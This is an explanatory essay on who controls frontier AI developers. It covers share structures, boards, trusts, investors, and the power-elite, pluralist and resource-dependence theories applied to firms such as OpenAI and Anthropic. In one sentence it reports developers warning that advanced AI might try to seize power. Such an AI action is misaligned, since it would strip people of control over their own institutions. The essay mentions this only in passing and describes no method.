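# Who steers frontier AI developers: one united group or many centres of control?

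## Frontier AI developers and the people who might control them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. As of December 2026, there are about a dozen, all in the United States or China. A few hundred executives, investors, directors, trustees and counsellors run, fund and advise them.

Observers disagree about how much control these people have and whether they act together. On the united-group view, one small, cohesive group directs the frontier developers in practice. On the rival-founders view, one or a few people run each developer and do not form a group with those who run the others. Supporters of the divided-authority view think that several parties inside and around each developer share control and limit one another's power. On the outside-constraint view, capital, computing power and competition determine what the developers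 do, regardless of who runs them.

Who controls frontier AI developers affects what a government could usefully do. If one group runs the field, competition law and rules on conflicts of interest are the natural tools. If each company answers to a founder whom nobody can remove, share structures and succession matter more, and cutting the ties between companies would achieve little. If outside forces determine what the companies do, replacing their leaders would change little.

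### The companies and their owners

Which developers count as frontier is a matter of judgement. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts its chart of the industry from 36 large model providers, many of them well behind the leaders. Eleven of the 36 matter most here.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. When it reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft's portion had slipped to 24% by September 2026, as Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported.
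- Anthropic makes Claude. Its owners include its seven co-founders, its staff, Amazon, Google and, since 19 November 2026, anyone who buys its shares on the Nasdaq exchange.
- Google DeepMind makes Gemini. It belongs wholly to Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes.
- xAI makes Grok. It is part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which sold shares to the public in June 2026 and in which Musk holds most of the votes.
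- Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains its models in-house. It is a listed company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.
- Microsoft trains models of its own alongside its stake in OpenAI. Its owners are a vast number of funds and individuals.
- The leading Chinese developers have varied owners. Alibaba and Baidu are listed companies. ByteDance is private, and its founder Zhang Yiming, its staff and international investors hold the shares. Huawei, by its own account, belongs to its employees. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose co-founder Liang Wenfeng also founded DeepSeek.

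In China, shareholdings reveal less about who controls a company than they do elsewhere, because the state has ways to influence companies that do not depend on the size of a stake. For example, a state-backed investor has held 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, and that stake came with one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board.

### Executives, investors and advisers

Executives run a company from day to day. They include chief executives such as Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Satya Nadella at Microsoft, along with presidents, finance chiefs and heads of research. Their power is the most visible of any group's and the easiest to overrate, because in most companies someone else can dismiss them.

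Investors, who put up money in return for shares, range from savers with a few Alphabet shares in a pension fund to venture capital firms and the state funds of Gulf countries. Many of the largest outside investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also sell these developers computing power and compete with them. When Anthropic went public, it placed a further $26 billion of shares privately with Alphabet, Microsoft and four chip companies, AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the technology commentator M.G. Siegler (2026) complained that people talk far too little about such holdings. Siegler acknowledged that none of them is a controlling position, which is what matters for who steers the developers, and inferred that the companies wanted to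 avoid raising red flags.

Advisers are the most loosely defined of these groups, so a claim that they steer AI is unclear unless it specifies which kind. Some are outside directors, meaning board members who do not work for the company. Anthropic's include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Others are trustees, such as the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. The rest are consultants, former officials and friends whom executives call before hard decisions. An outside director can vote to dismiss the chief executive, and a trustee can help to replace the directors, but a consultant can only persuade.

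One person can also hold several of these roles. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president, chairs its board and owns a large block of its shares. Such overlaps are hard to trace across the industry using public data. Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations linked by supply, investment, partnership and other ties. Because they mapped organisations rather than people, their map can show that Microsoft invested in a developer but is not designed to show who at Microsoft made the decision or whom that person knows.

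### How a company is governed

A share normally gives its owner a claim on part of the company's value and a vote. Shareholders use their votes to elect a board of directors and to decide a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's founding documents. The board sets the broad strategy and hires, pays and can fire the chief executive, who in turn appoints everyone below. Formal power therefore runs from shareholders to the board to the chief executive. In practice, the chief executive also has some power over the board, since they know the business better than any part-time director and often help choose who joins the board.

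A holder's voting share, the fraction of all votes that the holder can cast, equals the holder's fraction of the shares only if every share carries the same number of votes. Many technology companies issue a special class of shares with more votes. Suppose that each share the founders own carries ten votes and every other share carries one. Founders who own a fraction *s* of all the shares then cast 10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*) of the votes, which is more than half when *s* exceeds 1/11. Founders with a little over 9% of the shares can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. If each of the founders' shares carries *k* votes, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1).

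From here on, control means the ability to decide what a company does, or to appoint and remove those who decide, even against opposition. Influence means the ability to change a decision without being able to make it. A chief executive whose board has agreed to everything for ten years may therefore have control, or the board may just never have disagreed.

Control can also be indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic's trustees have no power to dismiss the chief executive. They can, however, elect and remove a majority of the directors, who do have that power, and this counts as control on the definition above. A chip supplier who threatens to send its chips elsewhere, or a star researcher who threatens to resign, has influence rather than control. The distinction is less clear when nobody can realistically defy the threat, and many of the hardest cases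 in this dispute are of that kind.

Control also depends on the matter being decided. Anthropic's co-founders can outvote all other shareholders on general matters but cannot choose the trust's directors, so the question of who controls Anthropic has more than one right answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic's purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

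This duty is weaker than it sounds, because the statute does not require directors to put the purpose first and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. To sue, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, if that is less. The duty mostly gives directors legal protection. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities to serve its purpose, and its directors could defend such a choice in court more easily than the directors of an ordinary company. The legal form does not affect who picks the directors, so a founder, a foundation or many small shareholders could control a public benefit corporation.

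### Why owners may not control

The classic account of the gap between owning and controlling a company is Berle and Means (1932), *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. Adolf Berle, a law professor, and Gardiner Means, an economist, argued that the owners of large American corporations no longer ran them. Their favourite example was the telephone company AT&T. When a great many people each own a small part of a company, none of them gains enough from watching the managers to justify the effort, and rallying the others costs more than any one of them could win. The managers therefore run the company, and in effect nominate the directors who are supposed to oversee them. According to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*, the one real power shareholders keep is to sell. Fear of a sell-off restrains managers, but very imperfectly, so selling counts as influence in the terms set out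 above.

Berle and Means sorted companies by how control was held: through almost all the shares, a majority of them, a legal device such as non-voting stock, a large minority stake, or management alone with hardly any shares. Microsoft is near the management end of that range. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to regulators, lists a single class of common stock with about 7.4 billion shares outstanding, so no founder or trust has extra votes.

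Most other American developers rely on legal devices that their founders or boards chose deliberately. At Anthropic, for example, the seven co-founders hold about 1.7 billion shares, including options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Based on The Tech Portal's valuations at the offer price, that is between 9% and 13% of the company, depending on whether one counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Yet they cast 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traced the design to Zuckerberg and Musk and to the New York Times, where a family elects most of the directors through its own class of shares.

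OpenAI separates ownership from control in another way. Microsoft held slightly more stock than the OpenAI Foundation at the 2025 reorganisation, yet the Foundation's board appoints every director of the operating company. The Foundation's stake and related rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. But its control comes from special rights, so it would keep control even with a much smaller stake.

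It is disputed whether such arrangements are a danger or a safeguard. Berle and Means feared above all that managers would enrich themselves at the owners' expense, and they looked to the law for a remedy, as *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (2025) recounts. Later economists worried more about perks and growth for its own sake, and some preferred private remedies such as better financial incentives for managers. Anthropic's filing instead describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and investors as the source of the pressure to be resisted. A follower of Berle and Means could reply that owners who cannot remove a steward can do little except sell, whether he serves the mission or himself.

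### Two separate questions

Arguments about who steers AI often conflate two questions. The first is whether one person or a handful can overrule everyone else inside each developer. The second is whether the people who control different developers form one group. Neither answer settles the other, because five companies could each be controlled by one person who hated the other four, or could each split authority among many people drawn from the same few dozen friends.

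Evidence on one question is therefore a poor guide to the others. The co-founders' 50.1% of the vote at Anthropic is strong evidence that control is concentrated there, but no evidence about whether Dario Amodei and Sam Altman act together. Google's stake in Anthropic, worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, ties two rivals together but does not give Google the final say. Small numbers are also weak evidence of unity, because a few hundred people can be as divided as a parliament.

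| | The people in control of different developers form one group | They do not form one group |
|---|---|---|
| Control inside each developer is concentrated | United-group view, strict form: a few leaders each command a company and act together | Rival-founders view |
| Control inside each developer is divided | United-group view, loose form: nobody commands a company alone, but one circle of investors, directors and advisers recurs at all of them | Divided-authority view |
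| Either way, the people in post have little room to choose | Outside-constraint view | Outside-constraint view |

The united-group view takes up two cells because its supporters can mean two things by it. The strict form requires powerful individuals who coordinate. The loose form requires only a shared circle whose members can get their way at each company, even if no one person rules any of them. The loose form is harder to refute, because showing that no chief executive is supreme does not disprove it.

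Supporters of the outside-constraint view can accept any answer to the two questions and still say that the answer changes little. Anthropic is again an example. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months. Whoever holds the votes has to find the money, which rules out many decisions a founder might otherwise make. An obvious reply is that the people in charge signed those contracts and could have signed smaller ones.

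The whole industry also need not fall into one row of the table. Meta has a founder with most of the votes and Microsoft does not, so a view that fits one company may not fit the other. Which developers a view covers matters just as much for the table's columns. Someone who believes that a united group steers frontier AI has to say whether the group includes Liang Wenfeng and Zhang Yiming as well as Altman and Musk, or only the Americans. A group without the Chinese developers might still steer most of the field, but it would have competitors it could not direct.

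## The case that a small, united group steers

The united-group view is much older than AI. It comes from a dispute among American social scientists about who runs the United States, and some people who now apply the view to AI developers borrow their terms from that dispute.

### Mills and the command posts

The best-known book in the dispute is *The Power Elite* (1956), by C. Wright Mills, a sociologist at Columbia University. Mills argued that national power had become concentrated in a few hundred giant corporations, the executive branch of the federal government, and the armed forces. He called the top jobs in these institutions "command posts". He defined the powerful as those who could get their way even if others resisted, which is close to control in the sense used above. He thought this ability came from their posts, and wrote that the hundred most powerful Americans would be powerless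 if they were taken away from the institutions they head.

Mills thought that the three hierarchies had produced one elite rather than three rival ones, partly because their interests coincided. During the Cold War the armed forces needed what the corporations made, and the corporations had come to depend on military spending. Leaders also moved between the hierarchies. John J. McCloy, a former president of the World Bank, became chairman of Chase National Bank in 1953, the same year that Winthrop Aldrich left the bank to become ambassador to Britain. Companies that dealt with the government had reason to promote people who already knew it, which encouraged more such moves.

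Background mattered too. Most of these men came from the top third of society by income and occupation, and many had attended the same few universities. But Mills put more weight on how people rose. If every circle admits and promotes the same sort of person, their members will tend to think alike whatever their background. He also warned against inferring a man's policies from his origins, since a rich man may champion the poor. Predicting what the powerful will do also requires looking at their decisions.

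Mills thought that advisers such as corporate lawyers and investment bankers, whose work took them from one hierarchy to another, did much to hold the structure together. He wrote that if an "invisible elite" existed, "advisory and liaison types" were its core, although he suspected that many of them had begun as agents of more powerful people.

### Leaders who look beyond one company

G. William Domhoff, a sociologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, adopted Mills's phrase in 1967 and defined it by the posts people hold, so that researchers could count the members. On his website, Who Rules America?, he defines the power elite as "an institutionally based leadership group" made up of the directors of large companies and the trustees of influential nonprofits that work on policy.

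In *Mills's The Power Elite, 50 Years Later*, Domhoff (2006) does not give generals the equal place that Mills gave them, because civilian leaders promptly dismiss officers who disagree with them. He also ranks advisers lower than Mills did. He counts an expert as a member of the power elite only if the expert has a senior job in an institution that the upper class controls, so a consultant or a visiting fellow at a think tank falls just outside the group.

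In *The Class-Domination Theory of Power*, Domhoff uses three kinds of evidence for power: who benefits, who governs and who wins disputed decisions. To judge who governs, he compares a group's share of top posts with its share of the population. A group with 10% of the population and 50% of the posts has five times as many as chance would give it. He finds the case for a group's power convincing only if all three kinds of evidence point to that group. He says businesses pursue their own ends on most issues and act together on the few that affect them all, such as taxes, trade agreements and opposition to unions.

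Domhoff's account doesn't explain why a chief executive, who has an obvious reason to look after one company, would look after business in general. The sociologist Michael Useem explained this through interlocks, the ties formed when one person, or one investor's representatives, sit on the boards of two organisations. In 1969, 1,572 of the 8,632 directors of the 797 largest American corporations sat on at least two of those boards. A director who answers for a bank, an oil company and a retailer cannot push for a policy that helps one and ruins the others, so he comes to favour what suits them all. That outlook makes him an acceptable compromise when industries argue over who should speak for business, and his posts let him call on several companies' resources.

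Useem's *The Social Organization of the American Business Elite* (1979) tested the idea on 2,003 of those directors and found that those who served several companies were substantially more likely to help govern public agencies, nonprofits and business policy associations. In a University of Oregon teaching table, *Social Cohesion and Political Influence of the Corporate "Inner Circle"* (2010), 9% of directors with one board sat on a federal advisory committee, against 25% of those with three or more. The shares belonging to an elite social club were 11% and 47%. We cannot tell from such figures which came first, since a well-connected person may gain both the board seats and the club memberships.

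Useem made a bolder claim in his later book *The Inner Circle*. In its opening chapter, *Organizing Business*, Useem (1984) argued that most business leaders in the United States and Britain cared about little beyond their own firms, but that a few, linked by shared directorships and ownership, had come to "exercise a voice on behalf of the entire business community".

That network has since thinned. In 1974, more than 90 people sat on the boards of five or more of the 500 largest American corporations, and by 2012 only one did, according to The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?*. In *From Classwide Coherence to Company-Focused Management and Director Engagement*, Useem (2015) accepted that ties were weakening inside the United States, though he saw new ones forming with business leaders abroad. He attributed this weakening partly to large institutional investors, who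 had pushed executives to focus on their own firms.

Defenders of the united-group view reply that business leaders can still reach agreement through policy bodies, even though their companies have fewer links to each other. Tom Mills and Domhoff (2023), in *The Policy-Planning Capacity of the American Corporate Community*, compared the 250 largest corporations of 1935–36 with those of 2010–11. The average company in the network was linked to about ten others in the first period and only about five in the second. But the share of companies whose boards included a member or director of at least one of six policy bodies rose from 60% to 77%. Much of the rise came from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, which was linked to 52% of the companies, compared with 20% for its predecessor. Shared membership shows that leaders had the chance to agree, but it doesn't show that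 they did.

### The argument applied to AI

The argument about AI starts from how few companies and people are involved. In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) observed that the main players had hardly changed in two years: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list includes no Chinese developers. At several of these companies, a few founders can outvote everyone else, so there may be only about thirty people whose agreement counts, at least among the American developers.

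A supporter of the rival-founders view would accept all of that. The united-group argument differs in its account of the ties among the thirty. Some ties are financial. The report stresses that OpenAI relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google, for money and computing power, and calls the result "an ecosystem of dependence rather than competition". Other ties come from shared careers. Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found.

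Useem's mechanism does not apply directly to AI developers, because a 1914 American law forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing corporations. Shared investors are the nearest substitute. Microsoft, for instance, owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and would lose money if either failed, so its executives have a reason to care about the industry as well as their own products. It is less clear how far such investors can act on that concern.

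The leaders also have access to the same governments. On 17 June 2026, at their summit in Evian-les-Bains, the heads of the G7 countries held a working lunch with AI executives, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Austin Sarat, a political scientist at Amherst College, saw this as confirming Mills's theory. In The Fulcrum's *At G7 Meeting, AI Titans Showed Themselves to Be the World's New "Power Elite"* (2026), he noted that nobody from the largest energy companies, media groups or armed forces was there. He quoted the news site Axios, which described the executives as "seated and treated like heads of nation-states themselves". The executives used the occasion to ask for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing AI.

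Mills thought that his three hierarchies drew together in a crisis, above all under a lasting military threat. Sarat explained the welcome in a similar way, arguing that fear that China will win the race for AI now has the same effect as fear of the Soviet Union had after the launch of Sputnik in 1957. AI Now's report similarly argues that the race helps companies win public support for their projects and escape regulation.

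The lunch is good evidence that the executives had access to governments, but weaker evidence that they had power. Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist who was alarmed by the lunch, conceded in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* that governments had invited the executives. Those governments could choose not to invite them again. The request for a forum is stronger evidence because rivals made it together, but only a forum built to their design would show that they could get what they asked for.

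Finally, the case rests on shared belief. Mukunda pointed out that the leading developers all say they are building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it while warning that such a system might try to seize power. On this account, the executives disagree about a great deal but agree on going ahead. AI Now's report adds that the industry presents its course as inevitable and regulation as an obstacle to innovation, which makes it hard even to raise the option of not building. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* is harsher, describing a near-religious story in which AI is good, regulation is evil and anyone who slows the technology has joined the wrong side. The article is a polemic and a poor guide to how many executives believe that story.

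The conclusion is that people with these ties and this belief will defend the common project when it is threatened, and that their posts will usually let them succeed. AI Now's report is stronger evidence of common interests than of a united group. It mainly covers companies, their money and their dependence on one another, and it documents few personal ties. Much of its evidence supports the outside-constraint view equally well, since a developer that cannot operate without Microsoft's computers may have little freedom to steer.

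### What the argument needs

The argument that a small, united group steers does not require a secret plan. Mills denied that his account rested on a "secret plot", although he had little doubt that the elite had sometimes plotted. He argued that the institutions grew together first, and the people at the top then noticed the opportunity and used it. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) makes a similar claim about AI, that the interests of populist politicians and a handful of technology companies are converging on hostility to institutional checks.

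The members of such a group need not agree on everything or like one another. Mills accepted that the elite had factions and clashing ambitions, and that knowing one another did not guarantee a common policy. Members of Domhoff's power elite also "do fight among themselves sometimes", according to *Who Rules America?*. A feud between two founders is therefore not enough to refute the view that a small, united group steers. Members need not be especially able, either. Jacobin's *Reading C. Wright Mills in the Age of Trump* (2026), a defence of Mills's book, credits him with exposing how often the people in command were incompetent and reckless.

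The view requires the leaders to have closer ties than executives in one industry and region would have anyway. If the leaders of frontier developers shared no more investors, former employers and boards than the leaders of other large American technology companies do, there would be no distinct AI group to explain, though there might still be a wider one of the kind Domhoff describes.

The united-group view also requires companies to act together when a threat affects them all. Under Domhoff's distinction between general and particular issues, a fight between two companies over whether the state should regulate them is good evidence against unity, but a fight over a customer is not. Mukunda's own evidence counts against the united-group view on this point. In the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, companies or executives from the industry, including OpenAI,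 Palantir and Anthropic, backed different candidates in what he called in some ways a "proxy war". The industry's billionaires spent more than $29 million on the race. Anthropic was also in open conflict with the Pentagon over its refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, while OpenAI had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

A defender can fairly reply, up to a point, that both sides in New York still wanted the technology built and disagreed only about the terms. But carmakers all want cars built, and nobody concludes that they form a united group. For the view to be interesting, it has to predict that members will act together on something they could have fought over. Its defenders also have to avoid an excuse that Mills left open when he wrote that there was reason to suspect, but "by the nature of the case, no proof", that part of the elite stayed out of sight.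 If they assume that every public split hides a private understanding, no finding could count against the view.

Finally, a group that steers must usually get what it wants. Tom Mills and Domhoff describe how American business leaders were largely united and still lost. Their advisory council had helped to design the first National Labor Relations Board, but it could not stop Congress from passing a much more pro-union law in 1935. Mills and Domhoff also credit the Business Roundtable with later victories, including trade agreements that most of the public opposed. One defeat would not refute the united-group view, but repeated defeats on matters that the AI leaders jointly cared about would.

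The New York primary is a first, ambiguous case in that record. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda replied that every politician now knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes, and that fear of such spending can be enough to influence them. If he is right, the money bought influence over future candidates even though it did not decide who won.

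## The case that control is divided

Companies that back opposing candidates do not look like a united group, but critics of the united-group view disagree about what should replace it. Some point to rivalry between founders, some to the many parties who can block a developer's plans, and some to outside pressure.

### Founders who owe each other nothing

The best historical support for the rival-founders view comes from Mark Mizruchi, a sociologist at the University of Michigan. As a graduate student in the 1970s, he drew on Mills and Domhoff to work out how the wealthy controlled the country, as he recalled in the Niskanen Center's *The Role of the Corporate Elite in Politics, with Mark Mizruchi* (2021). But by the time he published *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), he thought business leaders could no longer act together on large national questions.

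Mizruchi argues that business leaders lost their unity by defeating opponents who had held them together. In *Power without Efficacy* (2007), a rough draft of the argument, he described three forces that united them for about thirty years after the Second World War. The federal government taxed and regulated them. Unions were strong enough across whole industries that companies had to bargain. Large commercial banks, which lent to every sector and favoured none, settled disputes and disciplined executives who behaved erratically. In the 1970s business leaders fought back against regulation and unions, with great success. Union membership fell from 35% of the American workforce in the mid-1950s to under 12% by the end of the century. The banks then lost influence in the 1980s, and a wave of takeovers made chief executives worry about their own share price. Mizruchi concluded that individual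 business leaders had more power than at any time since the 1920s, but that as a group they were "weak, and ineffectual".

His argument, which concerns large companies in general, is that business leaders unite against strong opponents and divide after defeating them. If this also holds for AI, leaders who quarrel today might unite as soon as a government seriously threatened them all.

In *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (2016), Johan Chu and Gerald Davis, who study organisations, measured one part of the change that Mizruchi described. They compiled the board members of firms in the S&P 1500, an index of listed American companies, for each year from 1997 to 2010, covering 2,454 companies and 27,192 directors. They treated two companies as linked if they shared a director, and counted how many links it took to get from one company to another.

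A director who sits on *n* boards links *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of companies. One person on ten boards therefore creates as many links as 45 people on two boards each, and a network can break up after losing only a few dozen people who sit on many boards. Chu and Davis found that this had happened within a decade.

| | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of links per S&P 1500 company | 7.14 | 4.98 |
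| Average steps between two connected S&P 1500 companies | 4.16 | 4.97 |
| Directors on six or more S&P 1500 boards | 17 | 0 |
| Directors on exactly five S&P 1500 boards | 44 | 11 |
| Share of connected large companies within three steps of the best-placed one | 84.2% | 60.9% |

The cause was a change in whom boards wanted. In 1997, the odds of gaining another seat within a year were 2.2 times as high for a director with three or more seats as for a director with one. By 2009 the ratio had fallen to 0.66. Chu and Davis blame the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, after which investors saw a long list of directorships as a sign of inattention rather than status. In 2004, Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, began to recommend withholding votes from directors on more than six boards. Fewer than ten people were over the limit, so the rule could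 have had little direct effect, but it was a sign that attitudes had changed.

To test whether this change was big enough to explain the result, Chu and Davis simulated the appointments made over the whole period, running each scenario 100 times. When they used boards' actual recruiting habits, the simulated networks of 2010 came out close to the real one. When they froze those habits at the average for 1997 to 2002, the distance between companies hardly grew. Smaller boards could not account for the growth in distance, because the average board shrank only from 9.67 members to 9.35. New kinds of company could not account for it either, because the distances also grew among the 403 companies that stayed in the index throughout.

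Chu and Davis also estimated how the decline in interlocks affected political unity, but on weaker evidence. Executives who share a board tend to split their donations between the parties in similar ways. In a simulation, the average gap between two such executives in the share of donations going to Republicans grew from 24 percentage points on the 1997 network to 30 on the 2010 network. They had tuned the simulation by trial and error to resemble an earlier study's findings, so the figures illustrate a possible effect rather than measure one. Their data stop in 2010, but a University of Pennsylvania thesis by Singh (2023) extended the method to later years. It found further strong declines in interlocks, although women and directors from outside the United States became better connected.

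These findings weaken the mechanism that Useem described, but they do not rule out coordination by other means.

Founders' voting power is another reason to think control is divided, and it applies to AI in particular. Mills's point about circles that promote their own sort does not fit Zuckerberg, because nobody promoted him to run Meta or can remove him, so he has no circle of peers to satisfy. Chu and Davis noticed that companies which had recently gone public were giving their founders far more votes than earlier companies had. At Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, the three founders held shares with 150 votes each. By the formula given earlier, founders with such shares need just over 1/151 of the company, less than 0.7%, to outvote everyone else. This argument does not cover Microsoft, whose chief executive is a hired manager, or OpenAI, whose board once dismissed Altman.

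Domhoff has replied that Mizruchi misunderstood what had united business leaders. Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or Is There Continuing Corporate Dominance?*, argued that common opponents and the policy bodies discussed earlier had united them, not bank boards. Mills and Domhoff therefore later called the decline of the banks "irrelevant" to whether companies could still form general policies. Domhoff also denied that business had ever made peace with unions.

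Domhoff's evidence that the group survived was that, since 1980, unions had shrunk, income had become more concentrated, and business leaders had largely got their way on trade and taxes. This shows that business won, but not that it acted together. If every company wants lower taxes, hundreds lobbying separately can produce the same law as a united campaign. Chu and Davis offered a different defence of the united-group view, that the elite may still meet where outsiders cannot see. Public records of directors cannot show whether this happens.

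Better evidence would come from issues that the developers had reason to fight over, such as a safety rule that would burden one of them much more than another. If their leaders agreed on a common position before approaching a government, and the developer that lost out kept to it, that would strongly support the united-group view. If each regularly spent money to defeat the other's position, that would strongly support the rival-founders view.

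### Many parties that can block

Pluralism is the theory that many groups in a society hold different resources and that none of them wins on every issue. Its best-known defender, the political scientist Robert Dahl, studied who got their way in New Haven. Pluralists accept that power is unequal, but they think the inequalities run in different directions, so that a group with little money may have votes, expertise, legal rights or skills that are hard to replace. Groups also save their efforts for the issues they care about most, which makes the winners vary further. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "countervailing power" for the related idea that power on one side tends to create opposing power on the other.

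The divided-authority view applies this theory to AI developers. Its supporters can name many parties with the power to block something. Anthropic's trust can keep the co-founders from filling most of the board. Staff can leave, and suppliers can withhold computing power. State attorneys general can sue nonprofit directors who neglect their organization's purpose. In 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, claiming it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. In China, the state has a seat on the board of ByteDance's main subsidiary.

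OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the clearest example of divided control. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft assured all OpenAI employees that it had jobs for them, and large numbers of them threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Altman could not prevent his removal, the board could not make it last, and neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote on the board.

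Several parties with vetoes can block many proposals even if each objects to only a few, but the effect depends much more on whether the parties disagree with one another than on how many there are. Suppose that *n* parties can each stop a proposal, and that each objects to a fraction *p* of proposals. If they object independently, the fraction that survives is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With six parties who each object to one proposal in five, only about 26% survive. If all six object to the same proposals, 80% survive, the same as with one party.

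The best reply from the looser version of the united-group view is that a developer may have a board, a trust and powerful investors and still be directed by one circle, if the same sort of person fills every post. After the crisis, OpenAI drew its new directors mostly from the top of government and the technology industry, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita recommended that AI companies seek directors with greater "cognitive distance" from them, meaning people who see the risks of AI differently from those who build it. He thought OpenAI's old board, with its many AI experts, had too little of this distance, and that the new one, with more mainstream business people, might too.

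Some of the checks are also weaker in practice than on paper. Courts in Delaware follow the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest, so a director who ranks profit above safety faces little legal risk. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and its large, long-standing shareholders can sue its trustees. *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but have no reason to sue trustees who approve something unsafe and profitable.

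Even strong checks let a party stop a plan but not choose one. OpenAI's board could interrupt Altman's leadership but could not replace him and keep the company intact. The divided-authority view therefore explains why developers abandon plans better than it explains the direction they are taking.

To choose between this view and the loose united-group view, a researcher would need to know which proposals somebody tried to block, who objected and who prevailed. If founders lost to trustees on one matter, to staff on another and to a court on a third, authority would be divided in practice as well as on paper. If those with formal power to check the founders almost never objected, or did so only when the founders were already wavering, the evidence would favour the united-group view. A trust that has never opposed the founders is weak evidence either way, because its members may have agreed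 with them or seen no point in objecting.

### Pressure from outside the company

Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), is the general form of the view that outsiders constrain what an organisation does. Every organisation has to get money, materials, staff and customers from outsiders, who can make demands in return. How far it has to comply depends on how badly it needs what they supply, how free they are to give it to someone else, and how few alternatives it has. Pfeffer and Salancik therefore explain what an organisation does by looking at what it depends on before looking at who leads it.

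Frontier developers depend on the handful of companies that sell the enormous amounts of computing power they need, and on highly skilled researchers, whom every rival wants to hire. According to *Amoral Drift*, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

Tallarita drew a similar lesson from Altman's return. OpenAI's planners had denied investors any formal say, but Microsoft could still offer to hire Altman and his colleagues. Tallarita thought the offer amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company's founding documents don't stop the people who know how to build its products from leaving to build them somewhere without the same restrictions.

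Tallarita then asked what would happen if somebody wrote a contract that closed every gap. He argued that a company with such a contract would attract less capital than competitors with vaguer ones, because investors want profits, as Matteo Gatti explained in a 2024 review for Jotwell. The best-designed company would lose the resulting "race to profits". Tallarita concluded that governments would have to manage the gravest risks. In the meantime, he thought the best hope was to make safety profitable, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

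*Amoral Drift* takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used the phrase for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. If a company avoids a harmful but lucrative practice, a bidder can offer to buy it and start the practice. Each shareholder sells if the extra money *g* is greater than *πd*, where *d* is the harm expressed in money and *π* is the probability that their own decision settles the outcome. In a company with a million small shareholders, *π* is almost zero, so nearly all of them sell, even if every one would prefer that the company keep avoiding the practice. Directors who expect this adopt the practice themselves to keep bidders away.

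OpenAI and Anthropic had few scattered shareholders when *Amoral Drift* appeared, so the chapter locates the danger in their staff and suppliers instead. Young companies cannot afford to pay top researchers or cloud providers fully in cash, so they pay partly in shares. Employees who earn only a salary would prefer a stable company, because they lose their jobs if it fails and gain little if it succeeds. Employees with shares could make a fortune from success, so they want more risk. *Amoral Drift* calls staff and suppliers with large holdings "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also bring the company to a halt by leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic had shielded their boards from ordinary investors, but the greater danger came from superstakeholders.

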